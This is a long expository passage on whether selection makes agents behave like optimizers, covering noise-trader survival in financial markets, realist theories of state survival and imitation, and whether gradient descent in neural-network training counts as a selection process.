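Noise traders act on signals that contain no useful information, or trade at random. Two influential papers by J. Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann, published in 1990 and 1991, suggested that such traders might persist. The 1990 paper showed that noise traders can affect prices and, by taking more risk, earn higher expected returns than rational traders. But it assumed a fixed number of noise traders, so it could not show whether they would survive. Higher expected returns don't imply survival either. A bettor who stakes everything on heads at favorable odds, toss after toss, has a high expected return but will almost certainly go broke.

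In the 1991 paper, wealth did determine traders' influence among investors. Overconfident traders underestimated the risk of particular assets, invested more in them and came to hold a growing share of total wealth. Blume and Easley object that the model takes prices as given, so the traders don't actually trade with each other. If overconfident traders came to dominate a market, prices would reflect their mistakes and rational traders might profit.

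De Long and his co-authors also argued that although almost every noise trader eventually does badly, a lucky few do so well that the group as a whole thrives. Blume and Easley reply that this conclusion depends on letting the number of traders go to infinity before letting time pass. If infinitely many bettors each staked everything on their own copy of the earlier coin, their average wealth after twenty rounds would be 38 times what they started with. With a thousand bettors, there is about a 96% chance that all of them would be ruined by then. Real markets have finitely many traders, so the group eventually disappears too.

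This reply undermines one proof that noise traders survive, but it does not show that they disappear from real markets. Real markets are incomplete, and Blume and Easley give only examples of what happens in incomplete markets. New noise traders can also replace those who lose their money. Mispriced assets do not show that irrational traders survive, either. Wren (2026) finds in *Does the Market Anticipate?* that a trader who recognizes a mispricing may do better to wait than to trade on it immediately, so the mispricing can persist for a time.

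### Recent models in which biased traders persist

Bayesian updating protects traders less than the earlier theorems might suggest. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) compares Bayesian traders with "no-regret" learners, algorithms that adjust their investments based on past results without assuming any model of the world. A trader's regret is the growth it missed by not following the fixed investment rule that turned out to be best. A trader survives only if its regret stays within a constant of every competitor's.

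This is a demanding condition. If regret grows as the logarithm of the number of rounds, the algorithm loses an average of less than 0.7% of growth per round over 1,000 rounds, and the average keeps falling. By the usual standards of computer science, it has learned successfully. Yet by then its wealth is only a thousandth of what the best fixed rule would have produced. Its share of wealth therefore shrinks toward zero when it competes with a Bayesian who considers a finite list of hypotheses that includes the truth.

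But if the Bayesian's list of hypotheses omits the truth, the Bayesian vanishes instead, however close the best hypothesis is. Small random errors in weighing old beliefs against new data have the same effect. So the less "rational" learner survives in this model because its competitors have slightly wrong models of the world, which is surely the usual case. Easley and colleagues assume that markets are complete and that all traders aim for growth, so the result doesn't depend on missing securities or differences in patience.

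In *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets*, Zhang (2026) assumes that disciplined traders and traders who follow emotion or trends help each other, and as a result both types survive permanently. Disciplined traders profit from mispricing, and their trading improves prices and makes it easier for the others to trade. Each type therefore does better when the other is common. In Zhang's numerical example, the market settles with 37.5% disciplined traders. If disciplined trading cost no more than the alternative, that share would rise to 62.5%, but the other type would still survive.

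Coexistence depends on this mutual benefit. If each type harms the other instead, the market can end up with only one type, and which one survives depends on the starting mix. Zhang's model has no prices and uses no market data, so it can't show whether the benefit to undisciplined traders outweighs what they lose. In their 2008 survey, Blume and Easley had already complained that economists often applied the replicator equation to traders "simply because it is there".

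*An Evolutionary Analysis of Narrative Selection* (Innocenti and Rozzi, 2026) simulates agents who receive the same kind of evidence but interpret it in five different ways. The most successful were conformists, who use their own evidence but trust it more or less depending on which reading brings them closer to the average belief. This protects them from extreme errors, and the average is a useful guide because inaccurate agents are more likely to leave.

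All five types survived, including the overconfident, but no type can disappear for good because newcomers of random types replace departing agents at regular intervals. The relative success of conformists is therefore more informative than the survival of the other types, but it depends on how the model scores accuracy. Agents form beliefs about what is happening in the current period, while selection compares those beliefs with the underlying probability. An agent who correctly becomes almost certain about the current period can therefore score badly. Survival also depends on this score rather than on wealth, so the model omits the mechanism behind the theorems of Sandroni and of Blume and Easley.

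### How fast wealth moves

The theorems describe what happens eventually, which may be too late to matter. When investors have identical preferences, those with incorrect beliefs must lose in the end, but *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* finds that even then selection is "excessively slow". This estimate comes from a model calibrated with plausible numbers, not from real investors' accounts.

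Brad Barber, Yi-Tsung Lee, Yu-Jane Liu and Terrance Odean reported in 2009 that trading cost individual investors in Taiwan, as a group, 3.8 percentage points of return a year in the late 1990s, while institutions gained 1.5 points. If that gap lasted and neither group added or withdrew money, institutions would double their wealth relative to individuals in about 13 years and increase it a hundredfold in nearly 90.

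Only part of this is selection for accurate beliefs. About two thirds of the individuals' losses were commissions and taxes, which went to brokers and the government rather than to better forecasters. Individuals can also add wages to their accounts, so they can keep making bad trades much longer than traders who live only on their winnings.

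## States and selection by war

One of the most influential theories of international politics uses selection to explain why governments of every kind arm themselves, watch their neighbours and try not to depend on other countries. However, a state that loses a war usually survives, whereas a firm that runs out of cash closes and a trader who keeps losing money loses influence over prices.

### Waltz's market of states

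The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz set out that theory in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) to explain why wars, arms races and alliances keep recurring among governments that have little in common. He started from anarchy, the absence of any authority above states that could protect them. Under anarchy, a state that neglects its security or puts ideology before expedience tends to decline, and other states copy those that do well. Waltz called these pressures competition and socialization. He thought they would make prudent conduct common even if few governments reasoned well.

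Economists had already made the same argument about firms that stumble on profitable policies. Rendall (2022), in *Realism, reckless states, and natural selection*, traces Waltz's version to Alchian, Enke and Friedman, although Waltz's book cites none of them. Waltz therefore did not arrive at the argument independently.

Many readers have instead attributed to Waltz a "state of nature", Thomas Hobbes's picture of people living without a government. Tong (2024), in *State of nature versus states as firms*, objects that Waltz hardly used the term and that he compared big states with major corporations. Tong thinks the comparison with firms also better explains how international competition changes states. Hobbes's picture explains why people without a ruler fear one another, while a market also changes the firms in it.

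In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (1988), Waltz restated his view that states ultimately seek security and that power is only a means to it. A state with too little power invites attack, and one with too much prompts others to arm and unite against it, so sensible leaders want "an appropriate amount". Waltz therefore expected states to protect themselves but to gather resources only up to a point.

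It is less clear whether Waltz derived states' wish to survive from selection or simply assumed it. Rendall reads him as deriving it from selection, but in the 1988 essay Waltz describes states as "wanting at least to survive" for the purpose of building a theory. If he assumed the wish, the prediction that states protect themselves follows from that assumption, and would follow even if no state had ever ceased to exist.

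Waltz noted that the death rate of states is "remarkably low". He asked which would still exist in a hundred years: the United States, the Soviet Union, France, Egypt, Thailand and Uganda, or Ford, IBM, Shell, Unilever and the tractor maker Massey-Ferguson. He thought the states were more likely to survive. The Soviet Union broke up twelve years later and four of the five companies are still in business, but Waltz was right that states generally outlast firms.

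### Mearsheimer's rational states

Like Waltz, John Mearsheimer is a realist, who explains international politics by the competition of states for power and security. But Mearsheimer keeps the optimizing model without relying on selection. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), he assumes that great powers are rational and want to survive, and concludes that they will try to gain as much power as they can, ideally by dominating their own region.

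Mearsheimer (2009), in *Reckless States and Realism*, argues that selection is a poor substitute for rationality. Waltz expected states to act foolishly quite often and to suffer for it. He accepted that his theory could not predict what a particular state would do, and claimed only to explain outcomes, such as the tendency of threatened states to form a coalition against an aggressor. Mearsheimer replies that a few great powers produce those outcomes, so if they often misjudge threats, we have no reason to expect the coalition to form in time. No effective coalition formed against Prussia between 1862 and 1870, or against Germany in the 1930s.

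Waltz's defence was that a theory of markets does not need a theory of the firm. The argument works for a market with thousands of firms, where individual mistakes largely cancel out and a badly run firm makes little difference to the price. It works less well for a system of five or six great powers, where one reckless government can start a world war.

Mearsheimer also argues that reckless states change what is prudent for everyone else. A careful state that may face a reckless neighbour has reason to build up more power than Waltz recommends, and perhaps to attack first. The neighbour then feels threatened and becomes more aggressive. Restraint may serve a state well among cautious neighbours but lead to its destruction among aggressive ones. Because the success of a policy depends on which policies other states follow (frequency dependence), selection does not push states towards a fixed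 standard of prudence.

Because Mearsheimer assumes that states are rational, he has to treat the German and Japanese attempts to conquer their regions as reasonable gambles for security. Rendall calls this reading of Hitler's foreign policy "preposterous". He also asks why states should be rational if selection has not made them so, since rulers' interests can differ from those of their countries. The choice between Waltz and Mearsheimer matters more for the common-cause explanation than for predicting wars. If Mearsheimer is right, states resemble maximizers because their leaders think ahead, so selection is not a common cause of their behavior and that of fig wasps.

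### How states die

Fazal writes in *State Death* (2007) that half the countries on a map of the world from 1816 no longer exist. She counts a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. By her count, 66 of the 207 states that existed at some time between 1816 and 2000 died, 50 of them violently. The 66 include the Kingdom of the Two Sicilies and Hanover, which disappeared when Italy and Germany unified, as well as Korea, Ethiopia, Austria and the three Baltic states.

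This amounts to about one death every three years. If fifty states existed at a time, about two thirds of one per cent of them died each year, compared with roughly 8% of American firms. The deaths came in waves, around the Franco-Prussian War and the two world wars, with long quiet periods in between. A state's survival therefore depended on how it fared in a few crises, so luck could matter more than if states had faced many small tests spread evenly over time.

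Lists of recognized states omit many non-Western states that died. The Asian Review of Books' review of *Before Colonization*, a study of non-Western states by Charles Butcher and Ryan Griffiths, mentions Dagestan (1834–1859) and Herat (1829–1863). Other states, such as Fiji, Korea and Cambodia, died and later returned, usually when colonial rule ended. Such returns have no counterpart in biology, and they undo some of any selection that conquest had produced.

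Even a high death rate would not be enough for selection. The states that die must also differ from the survivors in traits that can persist or spread, and Fazal emphasizes location. Buffer states, which lie between two rivals, are the most likely to die. In a 2004 article she reported that they made up 40% of the states that died. Poland, which its neighbours partitioned in the eighteenth century, is a well-known example. Suppose that 20 of 100 states are buffers, and that half of the buffers and 5% of the others die, whatever their policies. Fourteen states will disappear without any selection of wiser policies. Rendall cites a similar point by John Setear about the Second World War. Germany conquered Belgium and Norway but not Switzerland or Sweden, and diplomatic skill is unlikely to explain the difference.

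When a state does fail because of its policies, conquest can spread the winner's institutions. After Prussia annexed Hanover in 1866, the Hanoverians paid Prussian taxes and served in the Prussian army. This is closer to reproduction than anything that happens when a firm goes bankrupt. But an occupier may leave the local administration in place, and when a state breaks up, as Czechoslovakia did in 1992, there is no victor whose institutions could be copied.

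The conquest of whole states became rare after 1945. North Vietnam conquered South Vietnam in 1975, and Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990 but held it for only about seven months. Most other states that disappeared merged or broke up. Fazal attributes the decline to a norm against conquest that the United States has supported, and she warned that a change in American power or preferences could erode it. On this account, one competitor, the United States, largely determines how harsh the competition is, which no wasp or trader in the earlier models could do.

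The norm may also protect groups that are not recognized as states. The political scientist Douglas Lemke has collected data going back to 1810 on "territorial contenders", groups that control land whether or not other states recognize them. According to a book note from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, defeat raises the risk of death for these groups as it does for states, as selection by war requires. But the norm after 1945 seems to have lowered their death rate even more than that of sovereign states, and the findings fit a rule-based international society better than realism.

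Jason Sharman argued in *Sovereignty at the Extremes* (2017) that the survival of very small states is hard to reconcile with the usual picture of a harsh, competitive system. Nauru and Tuvalu have about ten thousand people each and no army, and could not defeat any serious invader. Some micro-states have even given up or rented out parts of their sovereignty and survived. A realist could reply that nobody has much to gain from conquering a remote island, so these cases are weak evidence about states on contested ground. That is fair, but it implies that selection by conquest acts only on some states.

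In *Empires of the Weak* (2019), Sharman extended the argument to earlier centuries, when states died more often. Selection can produce efficient armies only if inefficient ones disappear at a high and steady rate and if the differences between armies last long enough to matter. He doubted that either condition held, or that rulers could easily learn the right lessons from wars, whose outcomes have many causes.

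### Europe's shrinking number of states

The best historical case for selection by war comes from early modern Europe. The sociologist Charles Tilly estimated in 1975 that Europe had some five hundred more or less independent political units in 1500 and about twenty-five in 1900. Rulers needed soldiers and money to fight, so they built systems to tax, conscript and administer their subjects. Those who succeeded could fight bigger wars and absorb neighbours who had not. Tilly summarized this process as "War made the state, and the state made war". In *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), he added that rulers built these systems in different ways, depending on whether they had rich cities to borrow from or had to extract resources from peasants.

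Europe lost 95% of its political units over four centuries, an average of only about 0.75% a year, which is weaker selection than the total suggests. The losses were also uneven. Germany still had hundreds of small territories in 1800, and most of them vanished within a few years when Napoleon's victories led to a redrawing of the map.

Scott Abramson tested the account in *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State* (2017), with yearly data on European states from 1100 to 1790. Small states continued to thrive long after changes in warfare had supposedly made them obsolete, and they were common where towns had grown rich. Using variations in climate that affected how many people the land could feed, Abramson concluded that the growth of towns led to small, independent states rather than merely accompanying them.

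In *War Did Make States* (2023), Lars-Erik Cederman and co-authors found more support for the theory that war made states. They matched data on borders from 1490 to 1790 with data on wars, and found that warfare played a crucial part in states' territorial expansion, whether they looked at the European system as a whole, individual states or pairs of states.

The two findings are easier to reconcile than their titles suggest. If one of ten equally sized states conquers four others, five of the six remaining states are still small. Someone counting states would conclude that small ones do well, even though the conqueror now holds half the land. Abramson's result is evidence against the claim that war eliminated small states before 1790, but it is compatible with the claim that states that won wars came to control a growing share of Europe.

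Both studies examine which states lasted or grew. They can help establish that selection occurred, but they don't show how close it brought any state to an optimum, because neither compares what governments did with the best policy available to them. Studies of fig wasps and electricity companies do make the equivalent comparison for their subjects.

### Security or influence

Waltz responded to the point that states rarely die by comparing them to large firms in a market with few competitors, which seldom go bankrupt but still rise and decline. He argued that the fittest states are more likely to rise to the top and stay there. Rendall accepts this reply but thinks it changes the theory. Survival is easy enough that Norway, Niger and North Korea all manage it, but surviving as a great power is hard and may require different policies from those that keep a country safe.

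Sweden and Prussia illustrate the difference. Sweden dropped out of the competition between great powers and had about three centuries of relative calm. Prussia rose through war, became Germany, twice tried to dominate Europe and ended up partitioned. Sweden is the better model for a state that wants security, but Prussia had far more effect on world politics.

Rendall also points out that fitness in biology includes reproduction as well as survival. States occasionally reproduce by founding colonies, as Britain did in North America, but their traits spread mostly when other states copy them. He therefore defines a state's fitness as its expected influence over international relations, which covers both its chances of remaining powerful and its chances of being imitated. On this definition, selection favours great powers that behave as if they maximized influence, whatever their leaders believe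 they are doing. He thinks this explains why great powers gamble so often, whereas Waltz and Mearsheimer struggle to explain such gambles as a search for security.

A small model shows what his argument requires. Suppose 200 states start with equal strength. A hundred are cautious and keep what they have. Each of the others fights a war of expansion, with a 30% chance of becoming five times as strong and a 70% chance of being destroyed. Afterwards, about 100 cautious states and 30 expanded ones remain. The cautious states make up 77% of the survivors, but the expanded states have 60% of the total strength and include every great power.

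If the chance of success is lowered to 10%, expansion halves a state's expected strength, so it is a bad policy by Rendall's own measure. Yet the ten strongest states are still all expansionists. The aggressiveness of great powers therefore cannot show that aggression raises expected influence. Testing that would require counting the states that tried to expand and failed. Rendall does not define the fittest states as those that won, because he treats fitness as a propensity and a state can win by luck. But his main examples are famous great powers, which the selection of examples would favour in either version of the model.

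The time period matters too. A state that took the 30% gamble four times would have less than a 1% chance of surviving, although its expected strength would rise by half each time. Rendall agrees that a trait can increase influence in the short run and reduce it later. Extreme nationalism helped Germany and Japan mobilize in the 1930s, but it then provoked coalitions against them and led to their defeat.

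Rendall adds a second level of selection, among politicians within each state, to explain why some powers are now less aggressive. European monarchs once kept nationalists out of power because nationalism threatened royal authority, even though it made armies stronger. By the late nineteenth century, governments had learned to use nationalism, and it brought success both at home and abroad. Democracy has since favoured leaders who offer voters security. Rendall compares democracies to firms run by their workers, which may care more about keeping jobs than about maximizing profit but can survive because they are productive. Democracies likewise had enough resources during the Cold War to compete with a Soviet Union that tried harder to expand.

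This is a plausible history, but selection at two levels can explain almost any foreign policy. The theory can attribute expansion to competition abroad and restraint to competition at home. Rendall does predict that more democratic states will seek more security. To apply the theory more widely, researchers would need to measure the strength of each kind of selection before looking at what the state did.

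Selection theorists disagree about what states maximize because they have no agreed way to count success. Biologists can count surviving offspring. For states, theorists can count survivors, which makes Tuvalu as successful as the United States. They can weight survivors by size or influence, which favours conquerors. They can also count imitators, which allows a defeated state to succeed through the states that copied it. Napoleonic France lost its wars, but Germany adopted the nationalism that had made French armies so strong, and Germany later became more powerful than France.

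The choice of which quantity states maximize determines what the optimizing model predicts. Sweden seems to maximize security and Prussia influence, and an investigator who may choose the quantity afterwards can make either look optimal. The two quantities also imply different behaviour where biologists, economists and students of politics are supposed to agree. States that maximize security protect themselves but should stop gathering power before it alarms their neighbours, whereas states that maximize influence keep gathering it and will sometimes risk their existence to do so. A claim that selection makes states seek both survival and unlimited resources takes survival from Waltz and unlimited resources from Rendall.

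### Copying the winner

Imitation is the best reply to the objection that too few states die for selection to work. A government can adopt a rival's institutions within a few years of a war, so practices can spread even if every state survives. Waltz's example was the Prussian general staff, a permanent body of officers that planned wars in advance. After Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–71, the major continental powers and Japan copied it. Britain and the United States did not, which Waltz explained by their distance from the immediate competition.

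João Resende-Santos's *Neorealism, States, and the Modern Mass Army* (2007) examines a larger set of cases, the military reforms of Argentina, Brazil and Chile. Chile had just fought Peru and Bolivia when it hired a German officer, Emil Körner, in 1885 and began to rebuild its army on German lines. Argentina, which had a border dispute with Chile, brought in German instructors around 1900. Brazil was less threatened and reformed later, choosing a French mission after Germany had lost the First World War. The pattern fits Waltz well, since the countries under greater threat copied sooner and all three preferred to copy an army that had recently won.

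It also appears to pass the strength-of-selection test, though foresight could explain the result too. Barry Posen found something similar in Britain, France and Germany between the world wars. As Mearsheimer summarizes his argument, states follow realist logic when others seriously threaten them, and the habits of military organizations take over in safer times. A frightened government has more reason to study its rivals carefully, so we would expect this pattern from foresight as well as from selection, much as we did for large electricity companies in Texas.

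Such copying still counts as selection, even when it is deliberate, if people copy a variant because it has succeeded. Chile's reform meets this condition, with the military system rather than the state as the variant. Prussia's own reforms mostly do not. In the decades after Napoleon defeated Prussia in 1806, its officers developed the general staff by working out what future wars would demand, long before their system had won any. Selection later helped to spread the system they had designed through foresight.

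A government that copies others because they succeed, without knowing why they succeed, is likely to copy things that don't matter too. Chilean soldiers adopted the spiked helmet and the goose step along with German training. Such details suggest that the imitation was partly blind, although they may also have been a way to look modern. Copying for status can spread institutions that don't help anyone win a war. Dana Eyre and Mark Suchman argued in 1996 that many newer states acquired supersonic aircraft because modern states were expected to have them, whatever their security needs.

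Even governments that want to copy what works have little evidence to go on. Suppose the better of two military systems wins 60% of wars. A government that copies the winner of a single war chooses the better system 60% of the time, and one that copies whichever system wins most of three wars chooses it 65% of the time. To be right 95% of the time, it would need about 65 wars. Mearsheimer counts only four wars between European great powers from 1815 to 1914. Waltz himself remarked in 2008 that "state learning is not impressive". Mearsheimer adds that where reckless states are common, imitation may keep recklessness going.

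States also copy methods from one another more readily than aims. A government that copies the Prussian general staff already wants to win wars, or at least not to lose them. This copying can explain why armies came to resemble one another, but not why governments wanted to survive.

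## Gradient descent as a possible selection process

Gradient descent usually works on a single neural network, with no others to compare it to, whereas a government can compare the Prussian and Austrian armies before imitating the Prussian one. A neural network is a long formula that turns inputs into outputs, such as the start of a sentence into a guess at the next word. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers in the formula, and a large language model has billions of them. Training changes these numbers to lower the network's measured error, called the loss.

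### One step of training

A very small network with two parameters, $a$ and $b$, predicts $ax + b$ from an input $x$. Its only training example has an input of 2 and a right answer of 5, and its loss is the squared error:

$$L(a,b) = (2a + b - 5)^2.$$

If both parameters start at 1, the network predicts 3 and the loss is 4. The slope of the loss is −8 for $a$ and −4 for $b$, so a small increase in $a$ helps twice as much as the same increase in $b$. Writing $\theta$ for all the parameters together and $\nabla L$ for the list of their slopes (the gradient), one step of gradient descent is

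$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta).$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. At a learning rate of 0.05, $a$ rises by 0.4 and $b$ by 0.2. The network then predicts 4, and the loss is 1. Each later step is half as large as the one before, and the prediction approaches 5.

This does not look like a selection process, because there is only one network, gradient descent does not copy it, and there are no rivals to eliminate. Each version replaces the last whether or not it does better. At a learning rate of 0.25, the first step would raise $a$ by 2 and $b$ by 1, so the network would predict 8 and the loss would rise from 4 to 9. Gradient descent would keep this worse version, which a selection process would probably discard. Engineers who notice such a failure may go back to a saved copy, but then the engineers, not gradient descent, select which version to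 keep.

### Selection that follows the gradient on average

The argument for the equivalence of the two processes is that selection can behave like gradient descent. Let $f$ be fitness, which for the small network is the negative of the loss.

1. A parent with parameters $\theta$ has two offspring. One is an exact copy, and the other differs by a small random mutation $m$, which is equally likely to point in any direction.
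2. One of the two becomes the next parent. The mutant's chance rises with its advantage, $f(\theta+m)-f(\theta)$, although the less fit offspring sometimes wins by luck.
3. If the mutation is tiny, this advantage is almost exactly $\nabla f\cdot m$, which depends only on how far the mutation goes uphill. Its sideways part makes no difference.
4. Every mutation has a mirror image that goes equally far uphill but the opposite way sideways. The two are equally likely to arise and to win, so sideways movements cancel on average. Uphill mutations win more often than downhill ones, so the average step points along the gradient.

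The small network gives the same result. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose a mutation raises or lowers one parameter by 0.01, with all four changes equally likely. A mutant with fitness advantage $d$ wins with probability $1/(1+e^{-d})$, which is one half if the two offspring are equally fit.

| Mutation | Loss of the mutant | Chance that the mutant wins |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ up | 3.9204 | 0.5199 |
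| $a$ down | 4.0804 | 0.4799 |
| $b$ up | 3.9601 | 0.5100 |
| $b$ down | 4.0401 | 0.4900 |

Each mutation arises in a quarter of generations, so the average change in $a$ is $\tfrac14 \times 0.01 \times (0.5199-0.4799)$, or 0.0001. The average change in $b$ is 0.00005. The ratio is two to one, as in gradient descent.

But this is only an average. At that rate, the lineage would need 4,000 generations to move as far as one gradient step at a learning rate of 0.05, though stronger selection would be faster. Over those 4,000 generations, if the slopes stayed the same, chance would also scatter each parameter by about 0.3 in either direction, nearly as much as the progress in $a$ and more than the progress in $b$.

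### Where the equivalence fails

The derivation assumes a fixed fitness function, a genome that can vary continuously, tiny, symmetric mutations, and no recombination (the mixing of genes from two parents). Living things don't fully meet any of these assumptions, and dropping each one has a different effect.

If mutations in $b$ are twice as large as mutations in $a$, the average change in $b$ becomes 0.0002 and the change in $a$ stays at 0.0001. The lineage still improves, but no longer by the steepest route. Large mutations can also overshoot. A mutation of +2 in $a$ and +1 in $b$ points in exactly the steepest direction but raises the loss to 9, so it would win less than 1% of the time. Selection depends on a mutation's full effect on the loss, whereas gradient descent uses only the slope at the starting point. Real genomes are also made of discrete letters, so strictly speaking they have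 no gradient, only differences in fitness between similar sequences.

The equivalence still holds in a larger population if each mutation either spreads to everyone or disappears before the next one arises. If many mutations are present at once, recombination can restore the equivalence, provided that genes mix freely and the effects of mutations add up. These conditions rule out epistasis, where a gene's effect depends on other genes, and the splitting of one species into two.

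The most important assumption is that the fitness function is fixed, because this excludes frequency dependence. The nearest counterpart of frequency dependence in machine learning is self-play, where a program trains against copies of itself, so its task changes as it improves.

Epistasis and frequency dependence are also the main reasons natural selection often fails to maximize fitness. The derivation therefore covers a kind of selection that maximizes fitness more reliably, and ordinary training on fixed data resembles this kind more than it resembles evolution in nature. If the equivalence is sound, it supports an optimizing model of training better than population genetics supports an optimizing model of organisms, at least when the quantity optimized in the model is the loss.

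Critics object that the result was almost inevitable. Because mutations are equally likely in every direction, only the slope distinguishes one direction from another in the model. Any search that relies on tiny symmetric trials must therefore move along the slope on average, if it moves at all. By this standard, nearly every method of local improvement is equivalent to gradient descent, and the word "equivalent" loses much of its meaning.

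The randomness also differs. Most training uses stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the slopes from a small random batch of examples at each step. Suppose the small network currently predicts 3 for an input of 1, and the data contain two examples with that input, one with the answer 4 and one with the answer 2. The average slope is zero, but a step on the first example alone raises $a$ and $b$ by equal amounts, and a step on the second lowers both. The two parameters therefore always move together, whereas random mutations are just as likely to move them in opposite directions. Defenders of the equivalence reply that organisms also face a sample of circumstances, which could link changes in different traits. This is plausible, but the simple derivation does not include it.

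*Stochastic gradient descent on the epigenetic landscape* (2026) applies the same kind of equation to tumour cells and acknowledges this difference in the source of the noise. It claims only that the equation offers "a common language" for the two subjects.

### From a shared description to a shared mechanism

Frank makes a broader claim of unity. He uses the Price equation, which is an identity, to write one step of learning or evolution as

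$$\Delta\theta = Mf + b + \xi.$$

Here $f$ is the force, usually the slope of performance, and $M$ rescales it. The bias $b$ covers influences such as momentum, which some training methods use to continue in the direction of earlier steps. The last term, $\xi$, is noise. In the first step of the small network, $M$ is 0.05 for both parameters, the forces are 8 and 4, and the other terms are zero.

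Frank begins with a population. The covariance between fitness and a trait equals the trait's variance, $M$, multiplied by $f$, the slope of a line fitted to fitness against the trait. He then lets the population shrink towards a single point. The fitted slope becomes the gradient, but the variance goes to zero, so something else has to serve as $M$. In gradient descent this is the learning rate, which an engineer chooses. The derivation therefore no longer involves a population when it reaches gradient descent.

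Frank calls stochastic gradient descent a "quasi-population method" because it averages slopes over a batch. He interprets the recent path of Adam, a widely used refinement of gradient descent, as a population spread over time. But the slopes in a batch are all calculated for one network, and the earlier points on a path do not compete with the later ones. Frank says that his law is "not an empirical hypothesis", so it offers a shared description.

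Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, calls Frank's law "taxonomic rather than generative" because it sorts an algorithm into parts without identifying an evolutionary process that would produce them. He starts instead from evolution in a large asexual population, where fitness does not depend on how common a type is and mutation is blind. He answers the point about discrete genomes by noting that biologists have long used continuous equations for traits such as body size. He then proves that if the population's parameters are normally distributed within a small enough region, their average moves by the variance times the gradient of log fitness. The variance acts as a learning rate because selection can act only on existing differences.

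In the small network, selection closely matches gradient descent when the population varies little, but less well when it varies more. Suppose a population of such networks is centred on $a=b=1$, and each network leaves offspring in proportion to $e^{-L}$. If each parameter has a variance of 0.001, the averages rise by 0.0079 and 0.0040 in one generation, compared with 0.0080 and 0.0040 for a step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001. With a variance of 0.05, the averages rise by 0.27 and 0.13, only two thirds as far as gradient descent moves them with a learning rate of 0.05. The results differ because selection depends on every network's actual loss, which the slope at the centre predicts poorly in a wide population. Grimmer also gives a fuller formula that corrects for the curvature of the loss.

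Mutation keeps adding variance, so the learning rate would rise every generation. Grimmer controls the learning rate by following only a randomly chosen part of the population. The average of that part differs by chance from the average of the whole, which is a form of genetic drift, and the variance of this chance difference must equal the variance removed. If the learning rate is constant, both equal the variance that mutation adds. Stochastic gradient descent and several more elaborate optimizers become faithful simulations of Darwinian evolution once they include this noise, though Adam also needs a change to its momentum term.

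Grimmer therefore goes beyond a shared description by specifying births, deaths and mutations that would make a population's average follow an optimizer's path. But in his derivation the groups within the population are bookkeeping devices, and the full set of lineages is hypothetical. Someone who trains a single network calculates the path that such an average would take, but nothing reproduces or dies during the training.

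Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023), in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, also start with population genetics and prove that a class of evolutionary algorithms is equivalent to stochastic gradient descent in certain settings. Grimmer values a comparison this allows between trained networks and populations with high mutation rates. Networks often settle in flat regions of the loss, where small changes to the parameters do little harm. Selection in these populations similarly favours genotypes that tolerate mutation over those with the highest fitness, an effect called "survival of the flattest". Such a parallel is more useful than matching notation because biologists and computer scientists can each look for the effect in their own systems.

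*Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (2026) connects selection to gradients in another way. It describes a population of candidates that multiply according to fitness, disappear at a uniform rate and mutate slowly. In the limit, this becomes a replicator equation with mutation. With some additional terms, mathematicians can write such equations as gradient flows, the continuous version of gradient descent. In this case the distribution of the whole population follows the gradient, whereas ordinary training has no real population.

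### Selection without a population

One reply to the objection that gradient descent has no population is that selection doesn't need one. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) proposes a broader process with three conditions: a system's features vary at random, some of its states last longer than others, and the present state lasts about as long as recent ones did. Lewontin's conditions are a special case of this process. The paper's main example is a single combination lock, never copied, with 23 wheels of 26 letters each and one correct sequence. Trying one random combination a second, a person would need about $10^{25}$ years to find that sequence. If each wheel stops moving once it shows the right letter, the search takes about ten minutes.

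Arthur includes neural networks among his examples, and the small network partly fits his conditions. Its steps shrink from 0.4 to 0.2 to 0.1 as the loss falls, so better settings last longer. But Arthur counts whatever makes a state persist as an adaptation, and parameters also stop changing on a plateau where the slope is zero and the network performs badly. Gradient descent fits his first condition even less well, because its changes are not random trials.

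In *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference*, Iacovacci (2026) argues that the analogy between evolution and learning holds only for pure selection in infinite populations, and fails once there are mutations. For asexual organisms in a stable environment, he prefers to treat each mutation as a natural experiment, with the parent as the control and the mutant as the treated subject. The contest between a clone and a mutant in the equivalence argument fits this description well.

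Instead of running such an experiment, gradient descent calculates the slopes of the loss for all the parameters together, working backwards through the network's formula, and adjusts the parameters based on that forecast. In the small network's first step, the forecast fall in loss is 4 and the actual fall is 3, but no part of the method compares the two. The other possible small steps are never produced. One can still describe the steepest step as the winner of a contest among them, but that description is too broad, because it would also make long division a contest between digits.

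Calculating the gradient is also far more efficient than trying random mutations. In a network with a billion parameters, a random mutation of length 1 typically moves only about 0.00003 along the gradient. Even if every harmful mutation were rejected, it would take more than a billion successful ones for their average to point mainly uphill. Even if the two processes differ only in speed, the difference matters, because natural selection can't reliably remove a disadvantage so small that chance outweighs it, while gradient descent can keep following a very slight slope.

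Gradient descent and natural selection do share a lack of foresight. Both respond to conditions where they are, and neither accepts a loss now as a planned route to something better later. They also share the property that the strength-of-selection test looks for. If situation $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of the training examples and has loss $L_i$, the overall gradient is

$$\nabla L = \sum_i p_i\,\nabla L_i.$$

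A situation that makes up one training example in a thousand gets only a thousandth of the weight, so a network of limited size can be expected to fit common situations best, just as fig wasps are best adapted to the situations they meet most often. Gradient descent does this without a population. A process can therefore make corrections in proportion to how often a situation arises and how much it matters, which is what makes optimizing models accurate, without being a selection process in the ordinary sense.

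### Genomes and brains

Another objection is that gradient descent corresponds to the learning inside a brain, not to natural selection. In *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, a question on the forum LessWrong, CuriousApe11 (2023) pointed out that natural selection shaped the brain's architecture, initial wiring and learning rules. Engineers make the corresponding choices for a neural network, so their work would be the counterpart of natural selection.

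The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes largely agreed. He thinks evolution mostly produced an algorithm for learning within a lifetime, which includes what the brain finds rewarding. In his view, someone likes ice cream because they ate it and enjoyed it, and their genes contributed only the general taste for sugar and fat. Byrnes noted that other scholars, such as the psychologist Steven Pinker, give lifetime learning a smaller role, which would mean that natural selection shaped the content of the mind more directly.

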